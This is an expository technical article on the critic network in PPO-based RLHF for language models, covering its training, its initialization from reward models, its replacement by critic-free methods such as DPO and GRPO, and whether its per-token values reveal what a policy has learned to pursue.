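# How much the critic in language-model RLHF revealed about learned goals

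## What the critic was, how it was trained and why it was dropped

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to write answers that this network scores highly. The form of RLHF that OpenAI developed between 2019 and 2022 also used another network, the critic, during training. At every token (a word or piece of a word) of an unfinished answer, the critic predicted how much reward the answer would go on to earn. Its purpose was to make the training signal less noisy, and it took no part in answering users.

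Much of the large-scale training of language models has since moved to methods without a critic. Developers made this change for engineering reasons, but it also affects anyone who wants to know what a model has learned to pursue. The critic forecast reward token by token, and those forecasts might have revealed a model's goals. Whether they did depends first on what the critic took as input, what it learned to predict and where its weights came from.

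### From demonstrations to PPO

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), is the standard example of the RLHF pipeline. The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT) and a pretrained model learns to imitate them.

Then comes the reward model. Engineers take the supervised model, remove the final layer, which turns internal activations into probabilities for the next token, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. Labelers rank several answers to each prompt, between four and nine for InstructGPT, and the network learns to give the better answer of each pair the higher score. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

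$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. A difference between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted the scores until the human-written answers averaged zero. A score of 2, or a predicted score of 2, means little to a reader who does not know that convention.

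The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the language model is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token. The policy writes answers to prompts, and the reward model gives each finished answer one score. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected and lowers that of tokens that turned out worse. It clips these adjustments so that no single batch changes the policy too much.

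Without some restraint the policy would drift toward any odd text that happens to score well. Engineers therefore keep a frozen copy of the supervised model, the reference policy, and charge the policy for departing from it:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. The policy thus receives a small penalty (or bonus) at each token and the reward model's score only at the end. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from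 collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) points out that PPO therefore has to coordinate four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. Usually, the policy and the critic are trained while the other two stay fixed.

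### What the critic computed

Like the reward model, the critic is a transformer that outputs a single number. The reward model's score counts only at the end of a finished answer. The critic's output, the per-token value, is an estimate of the return still to come, based on the prompt and the answer so far. The return is the final score minus the KL penalties from the current token to the end. Because these transformers process text from left to right, one pass over an answer gives a value at every position.

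The penalties make up a modest part of the return. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final policies with $\beta$ at 0.05, and the policies ended at KL divergences of 14 and 18 from the supervised model, an average total penalty of 0.7 to 0.9 points per summary. The critic therefore mostly has to predict the reward model's score.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of two ways of learning from preferences, describes this in reinforcement learning terms. Each answer is an episode, each token is an action, and the prompt together with the partial answer is the state. A state's value depends on the current policy, so when the policy improves, the correct value of the same partial answer changes too.

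The critic learns by squared error. In the simplest version its loss is

$$L_V = \sum_t \big(V(h_t) - R_t\big)^2$$

where $h_t$ is the text up to token $t$ and $R_t$ is the return that the policy in fact went on to earn. Training normally supplies one continuation from any given point, so each target is a single noisy sample. The guess that minimizes squared error is the average, and a critic with enough data and capacity would therefore output the mean return of the policy's continuations from that point.

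PPO uses these values to assign credit. An answer that scores 3 should be reinforced if the policy usually scores 1 on that prompt, but not if it usually scores 5. The same comparison for a single token is called the advantage, $A = Q - V$, where $Q$ is the expected return after choosing that token and $V$, supplied by the critic, is the average expected return at that point. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely.

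One could take the advantage to be simply the return minus the critic's value. The return of one sampled answer, however, carries the luck of every later token. PPO implementations usually reduce that noise by blending in the critic's later predictions. Their building block is the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

which is the change in the critic's prediction across one token plus whatever reward arrived there. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards if it is below 1. With $\gamma$ at 1, if the value rises from 1.0 to 1.6 over a token that costs 0.1 in KL penalty, the error is 0.5. Generalized advantage estimation adds up these errors from the current token to the end, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at each step. At $\lambda = 0$ only the next step counts, and the advantage is exactly as trustworthy as the critic. At $\lambda =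 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ the intermediate values cancel, and the return minus the current value remains. The critic's own training target can use the same blend, in which case the critic learns partly from its own later outputs.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *LE CRITIQUE* that at $\lambda = 1$ an imperfect critic makes the policy's updates noisier but leaves them correct on average. A run can therefore produce a good policy alongside a poor critic, so successful training is only weak evidence that the critic's per-token values were accurate. Their accuracy has to be measured separately.

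Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) documented typical settings in detail in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They rebuilt Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, in which a model learns to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They set $\beta$ to 0.05, the discount to 1, $\lambda$ to 0.95 and value clipping to 0.2.

The discount of 1 means that the score at the end counts in full at the first token, so distance from the end cannot explain a low value early in a summary. Summaries had at most 53 tokens. With a $\lambda$ of 0.95, the error at the 53rd token enters the first token's advantage with a weight of $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%, so credit for the opening words depended largely on the critic's intermediate predictions. Value clipping removes the incentive to move any value more than 0.2 from what it was when the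 policy generated the batch. That limit is small compared with the standard deviations of the reward models' scores, which were roughly 1.4 to 1.9, but a run of one million episodes in batches of 512 gave the critic nearly 2,000 batches in which to adjust its values.

### Where the critic's starting weights came from

Critics have started as a layer on the policy, a copy of the reward model or a copy of the supervised model, and this choice affects what their value estimates could represent.

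Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied PPO with a KL penalty to a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters. Their critic shared the policy's network, according to Stiennon and colleagues, who compared their own design with it a year later. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an ICLR Blogposts reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, refers to the "policy's value head", a head being a small output layer on a shared network. Such a critic computes its values from the same internal activations that the policy uses to choose its tokens. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to include the reward model in the shared network and gave up. They had at most 60,000 human judgements for the reward model against two million episodes for the policy, and found it hard to perform well on both tasks without overfitting the reward model.

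In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own transformer, the same size as the policy, and initialized it with the reward model's parameters. They separated the critic from the policy because updates to a shared critic could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. In a direct comparison, the separate critic led to higher reward but used more memory.

OpenAI kept the recipe for InstructGPT but changed the size of the critic, which bears on how much it could represent about its policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a single reward model of 6 billion parameters and critics of the same size, initialized from it, for policies of every size up to 175 billion. Reward models of 175 billion parameters had trained less stably, which made them worse starting points for a critic, and they would have needed considerably more compute.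 The largest policy therefore had a critic about one twenty-ninth its size, which took the policy's text as input and had no access to its activations.

Open research projects adopted the practice, and both *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and Huang and colleagues' reproduction start the critic from the reward model. But *VinePPO* (2024), a paper on assigning credit in the training of language models, cites Zheng and colleagues for the practice of often starting the critic from the supervised model, or from the reward model when one is available. A reward model may not be available in mathematics and programming, where developers can often use a verifiable reward instead, meaning that a program checks whether the answer is correct. The obvious starting point for the critic is then the supervised checkpoint with a new output layer.

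In RLHF on human preferences from 2020 onward, critics typically started from the reward model. The critic in OpenAI's first system did not, and where a program computes the reward, there is no reward model to start from. Even a critic that starts from the reward model then learns from returns, and how much of the reward model survives in its value estimates is disputed.

### Why training moved away from the critic

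Four networks take up a lot of memory. Huang and colleagues observed that PPO programs typically load three or four models into GPU memory, and for their 6.9-billion-parameter runs they had to move the reference policy and the reward model to CPUs. Zheng and colleagues complained that PPO was hard to train and scale because four networks had to be coordinated, that it was sensitive to its settings, and that the cost of trial and error kept researchers from attempting RLHF.

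Some developers stopped using reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, with no separate reward model and no critic. Others kept reinforcement learning but replaced the critic with an average of rewards. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average for the whole group. RLOO, from Ahmadian and colleagues in the same year, compares each answer's reward with the average of the others.

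Suppose a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem, one right (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0). GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Under RLOO the right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1/3. Leaving aside the further rescaling in the original GRPO, the GRPO advantages equal the RLOO ones multiplied by a constant, here three quarters. Both methods give every token of an answer the same advantage, so a wrong step in line nine counts no more heavily than the eight sound lines before it.

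Venkatraman and colleagues place the training of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, in this line of work. They give two reasons for the shift. Methods without a critic don't require engineers to build and maintain a separate value model, and they often perform better when the critic fits the returns poorly. But these methods lose token-level credit, and they leave some hardware idle because training has to wait for the slowest answer in each group. *LE CRITIQUE* itself proposes bringing critics back in an improved form, again to improve training.

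Memory, tuning and final performance matter to someone who wants a better policy, but they have no bearing on what a person could learn about the policy from the critic's values. Even when critics were standard, Zheng and colleagues looked outside the critic for signs of trouble. They recommended watching the policy's perplexity (a measure of how uncertain its predictions are), the length of its responses and its divergence from the supervised model, and found these more informative about training stability than the reward and loss curves.

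### Three kinds of information about a goal

A critic's values can be relevant to a model's "goal" in more than one sense of the word, and much of the disagreement about what was lost when the critic was dropped comes from people using different senses.

*Reward content* is what the training reward favours. It is a property of the reward model or checking program, and it can differ from what the designers intended. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to the end of a reference summary raised the smaller model's score about two times in three. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs, a 1-billion-parameter policy reached a higher reward with summaries that ran words together.

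The critic learns to predict *expected return*, which is how much of that reward the policy is likely to get from a given point onward. Expected return depends on the policy's abilities as well as on the reward. A half-written proof has a much higher expected return for a policy that can finish it than for one that can't, even when the same checker grades both.

A policy's *pursued goal* is what its behaviour aims at. This goal is often ambiguous even when the behaviour is clear. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy but were not told to penalize copying, so copying was a safe way to score well. The summaries and rewards fit both a policy that aims at accuracy and copies to achieve it, and a policy that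 aims to copy.

One view is that the critic held little information beyond what was in the reward model, because it usually began as a copy of that network and then learned to predict its scores. If so, anyone who still has the reward model has lost almost nothing. The opposing view is that the critic revealed things about the policy that no other method could with so little compute, because a single pass over the text showed how that particular policy's expected reward changed from token to token.

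## What a perfectly trained critic would contain

Real critics made errors, which makes the two views hard to compare directly. This section therefore begins with an ideal critic, whose value at each token equals the true average return. It sets an upper limit on what accurate values could reveal about a policy.

### The value of an unfinished response

Let $h_t$ be the prompt $x$ together with the response so far, $a_t$ the next token and $T$ the last position. The value of $h_t$ under a policy $\pi$ is

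$$V^{\pi}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid h_k)} \;\Big|\; h_t \Big]$$

The bracket contains the return, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the ways the policy might finish the response. On average, the log-ratio at a position equals the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token probabilities there, so the second term is $\beta$ times the divergence the policy will accumulate over the rest of the response.

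Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, prove that a given policy has exactly one value function of this kind. Their proof assumes a discount below 1, but responses of limited length don't need that assumption, because one can work backward from the end. The value of a finished response is its score. One token earlier, the value is an average over the possible last tokens, and the same step repeats back to the prompt:

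$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Big[ V^{\pi}(ha) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)} \Big]$$

where $ha$ is the text $h$ with the token $a$ added.

This calculation uses only the reward, the policy, the reference policy and $\beta$. Two perfect critics would therefore agree on every text the policy could produce, even if one had started as a copy of the reward model and the other as a copy of the supervised model. Anyone who kept those four things could in principle reconstruct every value, so a perfect critic would add no information beyond them.

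This partly supports the view that little was lost. The reward model alone is not enough, because it scores finished responses but does not determine which ones the policy would write. Reconstructing a perfect critic's values partway through training also requires the policy from that point. If the model calls a search engine or runs code, the reconstruction also requires knowing how those tools would respond.

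### Fixed in principle, hard to compute

The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer. Critic values raise a milder version of the same problem. The summaries in Huang and colleagues' experiment ran to 53 tokens, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{249}$ sequences of that length, which is too many to compute the exact average.

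Averaging the returns of sampled continuations gives an estimate of a partial summary's value. If the returns have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over 100 continuations has a standard error of 0.15. Doing this at all 53 positions in a summary takes 5,300 continuations, whereas a critic produces all 53 values in one pass.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues met the same difficulty in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), when they steered language models toward texts with a chosen property. Their method adjusts a base model's probabilities with a "twist function", which measures how desirable the finished text will be, on average, if the base model continues from a given point. The base model and the measure of desirability fully determine the best twist function, but computing it exactly means summing over every possible continuation,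 so they had to train a network to approximate it. A network can therefore be useful for estimating a quantity even when it adds no information beyond what already determines that quantity.

### The optimal policy and its values

The values are much easier to obtain for the policy that achieves the highest possible average of score minus KL penalty. Researchers call this policy soft-optimal because the penalty stops it from putting all its probability on the single best response.

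The derivation works backward again. Take a partial response $h$ and suppose that the optimal value $V^*(ha)$ is known for every possible next token. The optimal policy chooses its next-token probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\Big[ V^*(ha) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)} \Big]$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{V^*(ha) - V^*(h)}{\beta}\Big)$$

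In other words, the optimal policy takes the reference policy's probability for each token and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the value of what follows. The term $V^*(h)$ scales the results so that they sum to 1, which means that

$$e^{V^*(h)/\beta} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{V^*(ha)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the reference policy's average of the same exponential, one token later. Repeating the step to the end of the response, where the value is the score itself, gives

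$$V^*(h) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[ e^{r/\beta} \mid h \big]$$

The optimal policy no longer appears on the right-hand side, so its values depend only on how the *reference* policy would finish the response and how the reward model would score the results.

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ yields an identity that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, used to reinterpret DPO token by token. For every token except the last,

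$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)} = V^*(ha) - V^*(h)$$

At the last token, the score takes the place of the next value. So wherever the optimal policy gives a token more probability than the reference policy does, that token raises the value, and by an amount that one can calculate from the two probabilities. Adding up these changes from the start of the response gives

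$$V^*(h_t) = V^*(x) + \beta \sum_{k<t} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid h_k)}$$

The two policies together therefore give every value up to one constant per prompt, $V^*(x)$, and a single finished response with a known score is enough to solve for that constant. If this held for the policies that developers train in practice, a critic would be redundant for anyone who had the policy and its reference copy.

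Without the optimal policy, the constant has to be estimated from samples. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this for rewards of 1 or 0 by sampling several responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and argues that the error stays under control in realistic conditions. The error can still be large on hard problems. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time has an optimal value of 0.77, because the optimal policy concentrates on the rare correct answers. But 50 samples from the reference policy would contain no correct answer about 60% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0.

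### Why the identity fails for real policies

The identity holds only if the policy is optimal. At the start of reinforcement learning, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero. But a perfect critic would still assign a lower value to a summary that has just misstated the main point of a post than to one that got it right, because the first will on average score lower.

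Training moves the policy toward the optimum without reaching it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes PPO as "one approximate optimizer" of the penalized reward. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, adds a similar warning to a proof of the identity. The theorem describes an exact fit, not the result of training a neural network. Partway through training, a policy's log-ratios need not correspond to any consistent set of values for the training reward.

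Zhang's results also give the size of the shortfall. For any policy,

$$V^{\pi}(h) = V^*(h) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

where the divergence runs over whole continuations from $h$. To correct the values of a real policy with this formula, one would have to know the optimal policy, and nobody does.

The failure has a direct connection to PPO. With a discount of 1 and the KL penalty counted as part of the reward, PPO's one-step error is, for every token but the last,

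$$\delta_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The identity makes this zero at every token when the policy is optimal and the critic is perfect. For any other policy, it is nonzero somewhere, and a perfect critic's errors show which tokens should become more or less likely. The log-ratios record changes the policy has already made, while the critic also carries information about changes that would still improve it.

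A developer can test whether a policy is optimal without using a critic. The identity implies that all of an optimal policy's responses to a prompt have the same return, because any increase in score is matched by an equal increase in penalty. If ten sampled responses to the same prompt differ in score minus penalty, the policy is not optimal. A critic would have no noise to remove from an optimal policy's returns, since they don't vary for a given prompt.

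One could try to preserve the identity by changing the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is the optimal policy for some reward function, so its log-ratios always correspond to the values of some reward, though not necessarily the one used in training. If the policy has not yet changed from the reference policy, the implied reward treats all responses alike. Whether the implied reward is a better guide to what the policy itself pursues is a separate question. The policy's probabilities also do not determine a unique reward for each token, because adding to each token's reward the change that token makes in any function of the text leaves the optimal policy the same, provided the function is zero at the end.

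Brown and colleagues turned the relation between policies and values into a training method, KL-regularised Q-learning. Their model computes the Q-value, the expected return after a given token, as

$$Q(h,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)} + V(h)$$

and training pushes it toward observed returns by squared error, which changes the policy and the values at once. The policy is then always the best response to the model's current Q-values, by construction, but those Q-values can themselves be wrong. Brown and colleagues kept a value head on the policy network, starting from random weights, because the log-ratios only compare tokens at the same point and say nothing about the overall level. In their tests with 1-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue, the method reached rewards similar to PPO's. They also show that its updates match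 those of a modified PPO. Even a method built on the identity thus needed a learned value to go with the policy.

### A worked example

A small example shows how reward, value and policy differ. In it, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy begins its response with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the policy is equally likely to continue to a response that scores 2 or one that scores 0. After B, the response always scores 1.

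The reference policy incurs no KL penalty, so its value is the average score. This is 1 after A and 1 after B, so it is also 1 at the prompt.

The optimal policy has different values. After A, the formula gives $\log\big((e^2 + e^0)/2\big) = 1.43$. After B, no choice remains, so the value stays at 1. The value at the prompt is $\log\big((e^{1.43} + e^1)/2\big) = 1.24$. The optimal probability of A is $0.5 \times e^{1.43 - 1.24}$, or about 0.61, and that of B is 0.39.

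| Text so far | Value, reference policy | Value, optimal policy | Expected score, optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.46 |
| A | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After choosing A, the optimal policy has a 0.88 probability of producing the response that scores 2, so its expected score is 1.76. Raising that probability from 0.50 to 0.88 incurs a KL penalty of 0.33, and subtracting this from the expected score gives the value of 1.43.

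All three complete responses have a return of 1.24. The one that scores 2 has a penalty of 0.76. The one that scores 0 has a bonus of 1.24, because the optimal policy produces it about 7% of the time, while the reference policy produces it 25% of the time.

A half-trained policy might have learned to continue well after A but still pick A and B equally often. An accurate critic would then give values of 1.22 at the prompt, 1.43 after A and 1 after B. The log-ratio for the first token is zero either way, so someone reading only the log-ratios would conclude that the first choice makes no difference. The critic's value, however, rises by 0.22 if the policy chooses A and falls by 0.22 if it chooses B, which shows that expected reward is higher after A even though the policy does not yet favor it.

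The same example shows that a single value explains little. Under the reference policy, A leads to either the best or the worst response, while B always leads to the middle one, yet a perfect critic gives both a value of 1. They can be told apart only by looking at the continuations or at the later values, which after A rise to 2 or fall to 0 once it is clear which response the policy will produce. A value of 1 also doesn't show whether a response earns its score by being accurate, polite or merely long.

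The value of a partial response can also change while the reward stays the same. As the policy improves, the value of A rises from 1 to 1.43, although every finished response keeps the same score. The value rises because the policy has become better at completing A, but an observer who followed the critic through training might conclude that the reward had come to favour A. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) defines the value of a partial response by how the frozen base model would complete it, so under that definition A stays at 1 throughout. Two perfectly accurate critics can therefore differ by 0.43 on A because they evaluate different policies.

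The optimal value of A also depends on whether the policy controls what happens after it. Suppose that the score of 2 or 0 depends on whether a search tool happens to find the right page, with a 50% chance each way. The policy can no longer shift the odds, so the optimal value of A is 1 and there is no reason to prefer it to B. The formula $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ would still give 1.43, because it assumes the policy can influence the outcome. Zhang notes that the formula can fail for tools with random results. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, also shows that with such randomness the intermediate values no longer cancel when the log-ratios are summed, so the log-ratios alone are not enough to recover the reward.

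### What the KL penalty does to the reading

The KL penalty makes a value harder to interpret as a measure of what is rewarded. A policy that always produces the response that scores 2 after A has an expected score of 2 and a KL penalty of 0.69, so its value is 1.31. The optimal policy produces the worst response 12% of the time but has a higher value, 1.43, so ranking the two policies by the critic's output at A would put the one with better responses second.

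The optimal value also depends on $\beta$, the penalty coefficient, which the developer chooses. With the same reward and reference policy, the optimal value of the partial response A is 1.05 when $\beta$ is 10 and 1.97 when $\beta$ is 0.05, the setting Stiennon and colleagues used. For large $\beta$, Zhang approximates the optimal value as the reference policy's average score plus the variance of its scores divided by $2\beta$. The variance matters because a policy can raise its average score by favoring high-scoring responses, and a weaker penalty lets it favor them more.

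Some researchers leave future KL penalties out of the value. *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the value as the expected score alone, and the policy's choice of each token takes into account only the KL penalty at that token. Its version of the identity therefore has an extra KL term. In the example, this definition gives A a value of 1.76 and a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.61, because the choice of A ignores the later KL penalty of 0.33. Comparing values from two training runs therefore requires checking which definition each run used.

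With the usual definition, the penalty also makes the value drift upward within a single response. A perfect critic subtracts the whole expected penalty at the first token and nothing at the end. If a penalty of 0.8, typical of Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, accrued evenly over 53 tokens, the value would rise by about 0.015 per token even if the expected score stayed the same. This is small compared with the effect of a serious mistake, but over a whole summary it adds up to about half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores. Someone could mistake this rise for an improvement in the summary, when it only reflects the shrinking penalty still to come.

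## The view that little was lost

On this view, little was lost because the critic in the usual RLHF recipe received no human judgement beyond what the reward model had already learned. It began as a copy of the reward model and then learned only from that model's scores and the KL penalties. Its estimates also applied to a policy that changed with every batch, so a value from early in training described a policy that no longer existed by the end. The developer still has the reward model and can apply it to any finished response.

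On this view, the critic's values are forecasts of the reward model's scores, with some error. Researchers can learn what training favoured by studying the reward model, and how well the policy does by that standard by sampling its responses and scoring them. Even a perfect critic would add no information to the reward model, the two policies and $\beta$, and real critics are less accurate.

The steps of this argument come from papers on whether a critic makes training more efficient or more stable. Applying their findings to what a critic reveals is a further inference, because a critic could be unnecessary for training and still be informative.

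### What a reward model outputs before the last token

Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model means less than it seems to. In their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, Huang and colleagues applied the reward model's loss only at the end-of-text token. The output layer also produces a number at every earlier token, but training does not determine what those numbers should be.

They printed the outputs of a 1-billion-parameter reward model for a summary that begins "Been with GF for 5" and ends "leave me alone?":

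| Token | Output |
|---|---|
| Be | −4.87 |
| en | −4.47 |
| with | −5.85 |
| GF | −4.99 |
| for | −7.04 |
| 5 | −6.57 |
| (middle of the summary) | … |
| leave | −4.63 |
| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| end-of-text marker | 0.65 |

Only the 0.65, the output at the end of the summary, is a score. Huang and colleagues found that the outputs before the end were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model they looked at. The −7.04 at "for" would make no sense as a forecast of the score. The lowest score that reward models of this size gave averaged −5.46 over four training runs, and this summary went on to score slightly above the human-written average of zero. Centring scores on human-written summaries doesn't explain the gap between −7.04 and 0.65, because it adds the same constant at every position.

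The missing training signal also meant that the reward model could not give a valid score to a summary that reached the length limit without an end marker. Huang and colleagues assigned these summaries a fixed score of −1.

A critic that starts from this network initially outputs the same numbers. Reinforcement learning then compares its output at every token with the return, and Huang and colleagues write that the critic ends up "effectively acting as a per-token RM", or reward model. So if its values before the last token became meaningful, they did so during reinforcement learning. The critic did start out able to distinguish good finished summaries from bad ones, which is a useful basis for forecasting. Huang and colleagues recommended this starting point, citing earlier work in which it improved the first policy updates and reduced drift.

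### When the starting values mislead training

The inherited numbers can distort training before the critic is trained enough to correct them. Suppose a new critic gives the values in the table, $\lambda$ is 1 and KL penalties are negligible. A token's advantage is then the final score minus the value just before the token. The token "en", which the policy chose when the value was −4.87, gets an advantage of 5.52. The end marker, which it chose when the value was 0.24, gets 0.41. This difference doesn't reflect how good either choice was. PPO implementations often shift the advantages to average zero, which makes early tokens look better than average and late ones worse.

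*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traced a training failure to this pattern. The ByteDance team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition mathematics problems using a long chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. A program gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. When the critic started from a reward model, the policy's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell.

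The program had no evident reason to favour short responses, so Yuan and colleagues looked at the advantages. Earlier tokens tended to have higher advantages. They concluded that the reward model scored earlier tokens lower because the text was less complete at that point. The critic's values therefore rose along the response regardless of its quality, and PPO treated each rise as an improvement.

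The researchers' remedy was to train the critic before the policy. They froze the policy, had it write responses, and fitted the critic to the rewards those responses received. When PPO began from this critic, the responses no longer collapsed in length.

Yuan and colleagues also changed how the critic learned during PPO. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, in the critic's target 1,000 tokens earlier. At that distance the critic learns almost entirely from its own later outputs. They therefore set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic and kept 0.95 for the policy's advantages. In their tests with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, models trained with plain PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) on the first attempt. Critic pre-training without separate $\lambda$ settings raised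 this to 29.4%, and both changes together raised it to 41.9%. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 35.8%.

This failure supports the view that little was lost, at least for long responses under the older settings. Early values could stay close to meaningless inherited numbers for a long time because so little of the final reward reached them. Anyone who used such a critic to study the policy would mostly have been measuring how complete the text was, as scored by the reward model.

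The critic's pre-training results suggest otherwise. Its loss fell quickly at first and then slowly, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as the critic first adjusting to the range of the rewards and then learning which tokens help. The later phase mattered for the policy. After 100 steps of PPO, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pre-training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. If the copied reward model had already contained everything useful, the second 50 steps should have made little difference. But Yuan and colleagues infer what the critic learned in those steps from the shape of a loss curve.

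In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had raised the problem of how to initialize the critic. They called the reward model a "less-than-perfect choice" of starting point because a critic has to give feedback at every step, whereas a reward model scores a whole response. They compared it with starting from the supervised model with a random output layer, and with pre-training the critic until its prediction loss approached zero. Starting from the reward model or the supervised model affected only the early phase of training and led to similar final results. Pre-training the critic made the whole process more stable, and they included it in PPO-max, their recommended version of PPO.

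Zheng and colleagues found that training progressed similarly whichever of the two networks the critic started from. This might mean that the critic's origin as a copy tells us little about what it finally contained, but two critics could disagree about many individual tokens and still produce equally good policies.

### A value model that never follows the policy

A stronger argument for redundancy applies wherever the critic started. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that no new human judgements arrive during reinforcement learning. The reward model learns from a fixed set of judgements, and the critic learns from the reward model. Training the critic therefore adds no new reward signal, and a developer could instead train a value model on the original judgements. They call the two routes "informationally equivalent", while noting that rewards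 and values are different quantities. The machine learning conference ICLR accepted the paper as a poster in 2026.

Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization, puts this into practice. It first trains a "global value model" on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with scored answers from several language models. The value model learns to predict an answer's score at the last token and to match its own output one token later at each earlier token. It also takes in a sample of a policy's answers to other prompts, as a clue to which policy is writing. The developer then freezes the value model and uses its outputs as the advantages in PPO, which at that stage needs neither a reward model nor a trainable critic.

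Huang, Wang and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks in which a language model judges chat responses. When they started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they had fine-tuned themselves, the method did about as well as PPO, scoring, for example, 11.8 on Arena-Hard against PPO's 11.7. When they started from Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model, it scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard against PPO's 36.3, and 42.6 on AlpacaEval 2 against 35.0. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it reduced memory use from 41 to 28 gigabytes per GPU and the time per step from 23 to 13 seconds.

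Policies trained with a frozen value model thus performed at least as well as those trained with a critic that kept adapting to them. This is good evidence that chat models of this size can be trained without an adapting critic, and so without whatever PPO's critic learned about its own policy.

The theoretical argument is weaker. Its central lemma assumes that the reward model's values and the pretrained value model's values are both close to the policy's true values, and concludes that they produce nearly the same policy updates. But any two estimates close to the same quantity are close to each other. The lemma also assumes the harder thing to establish, that a frozen model can stay close to values that change as the policy changes. Huang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed value model may fail if conditions change a lot during training.

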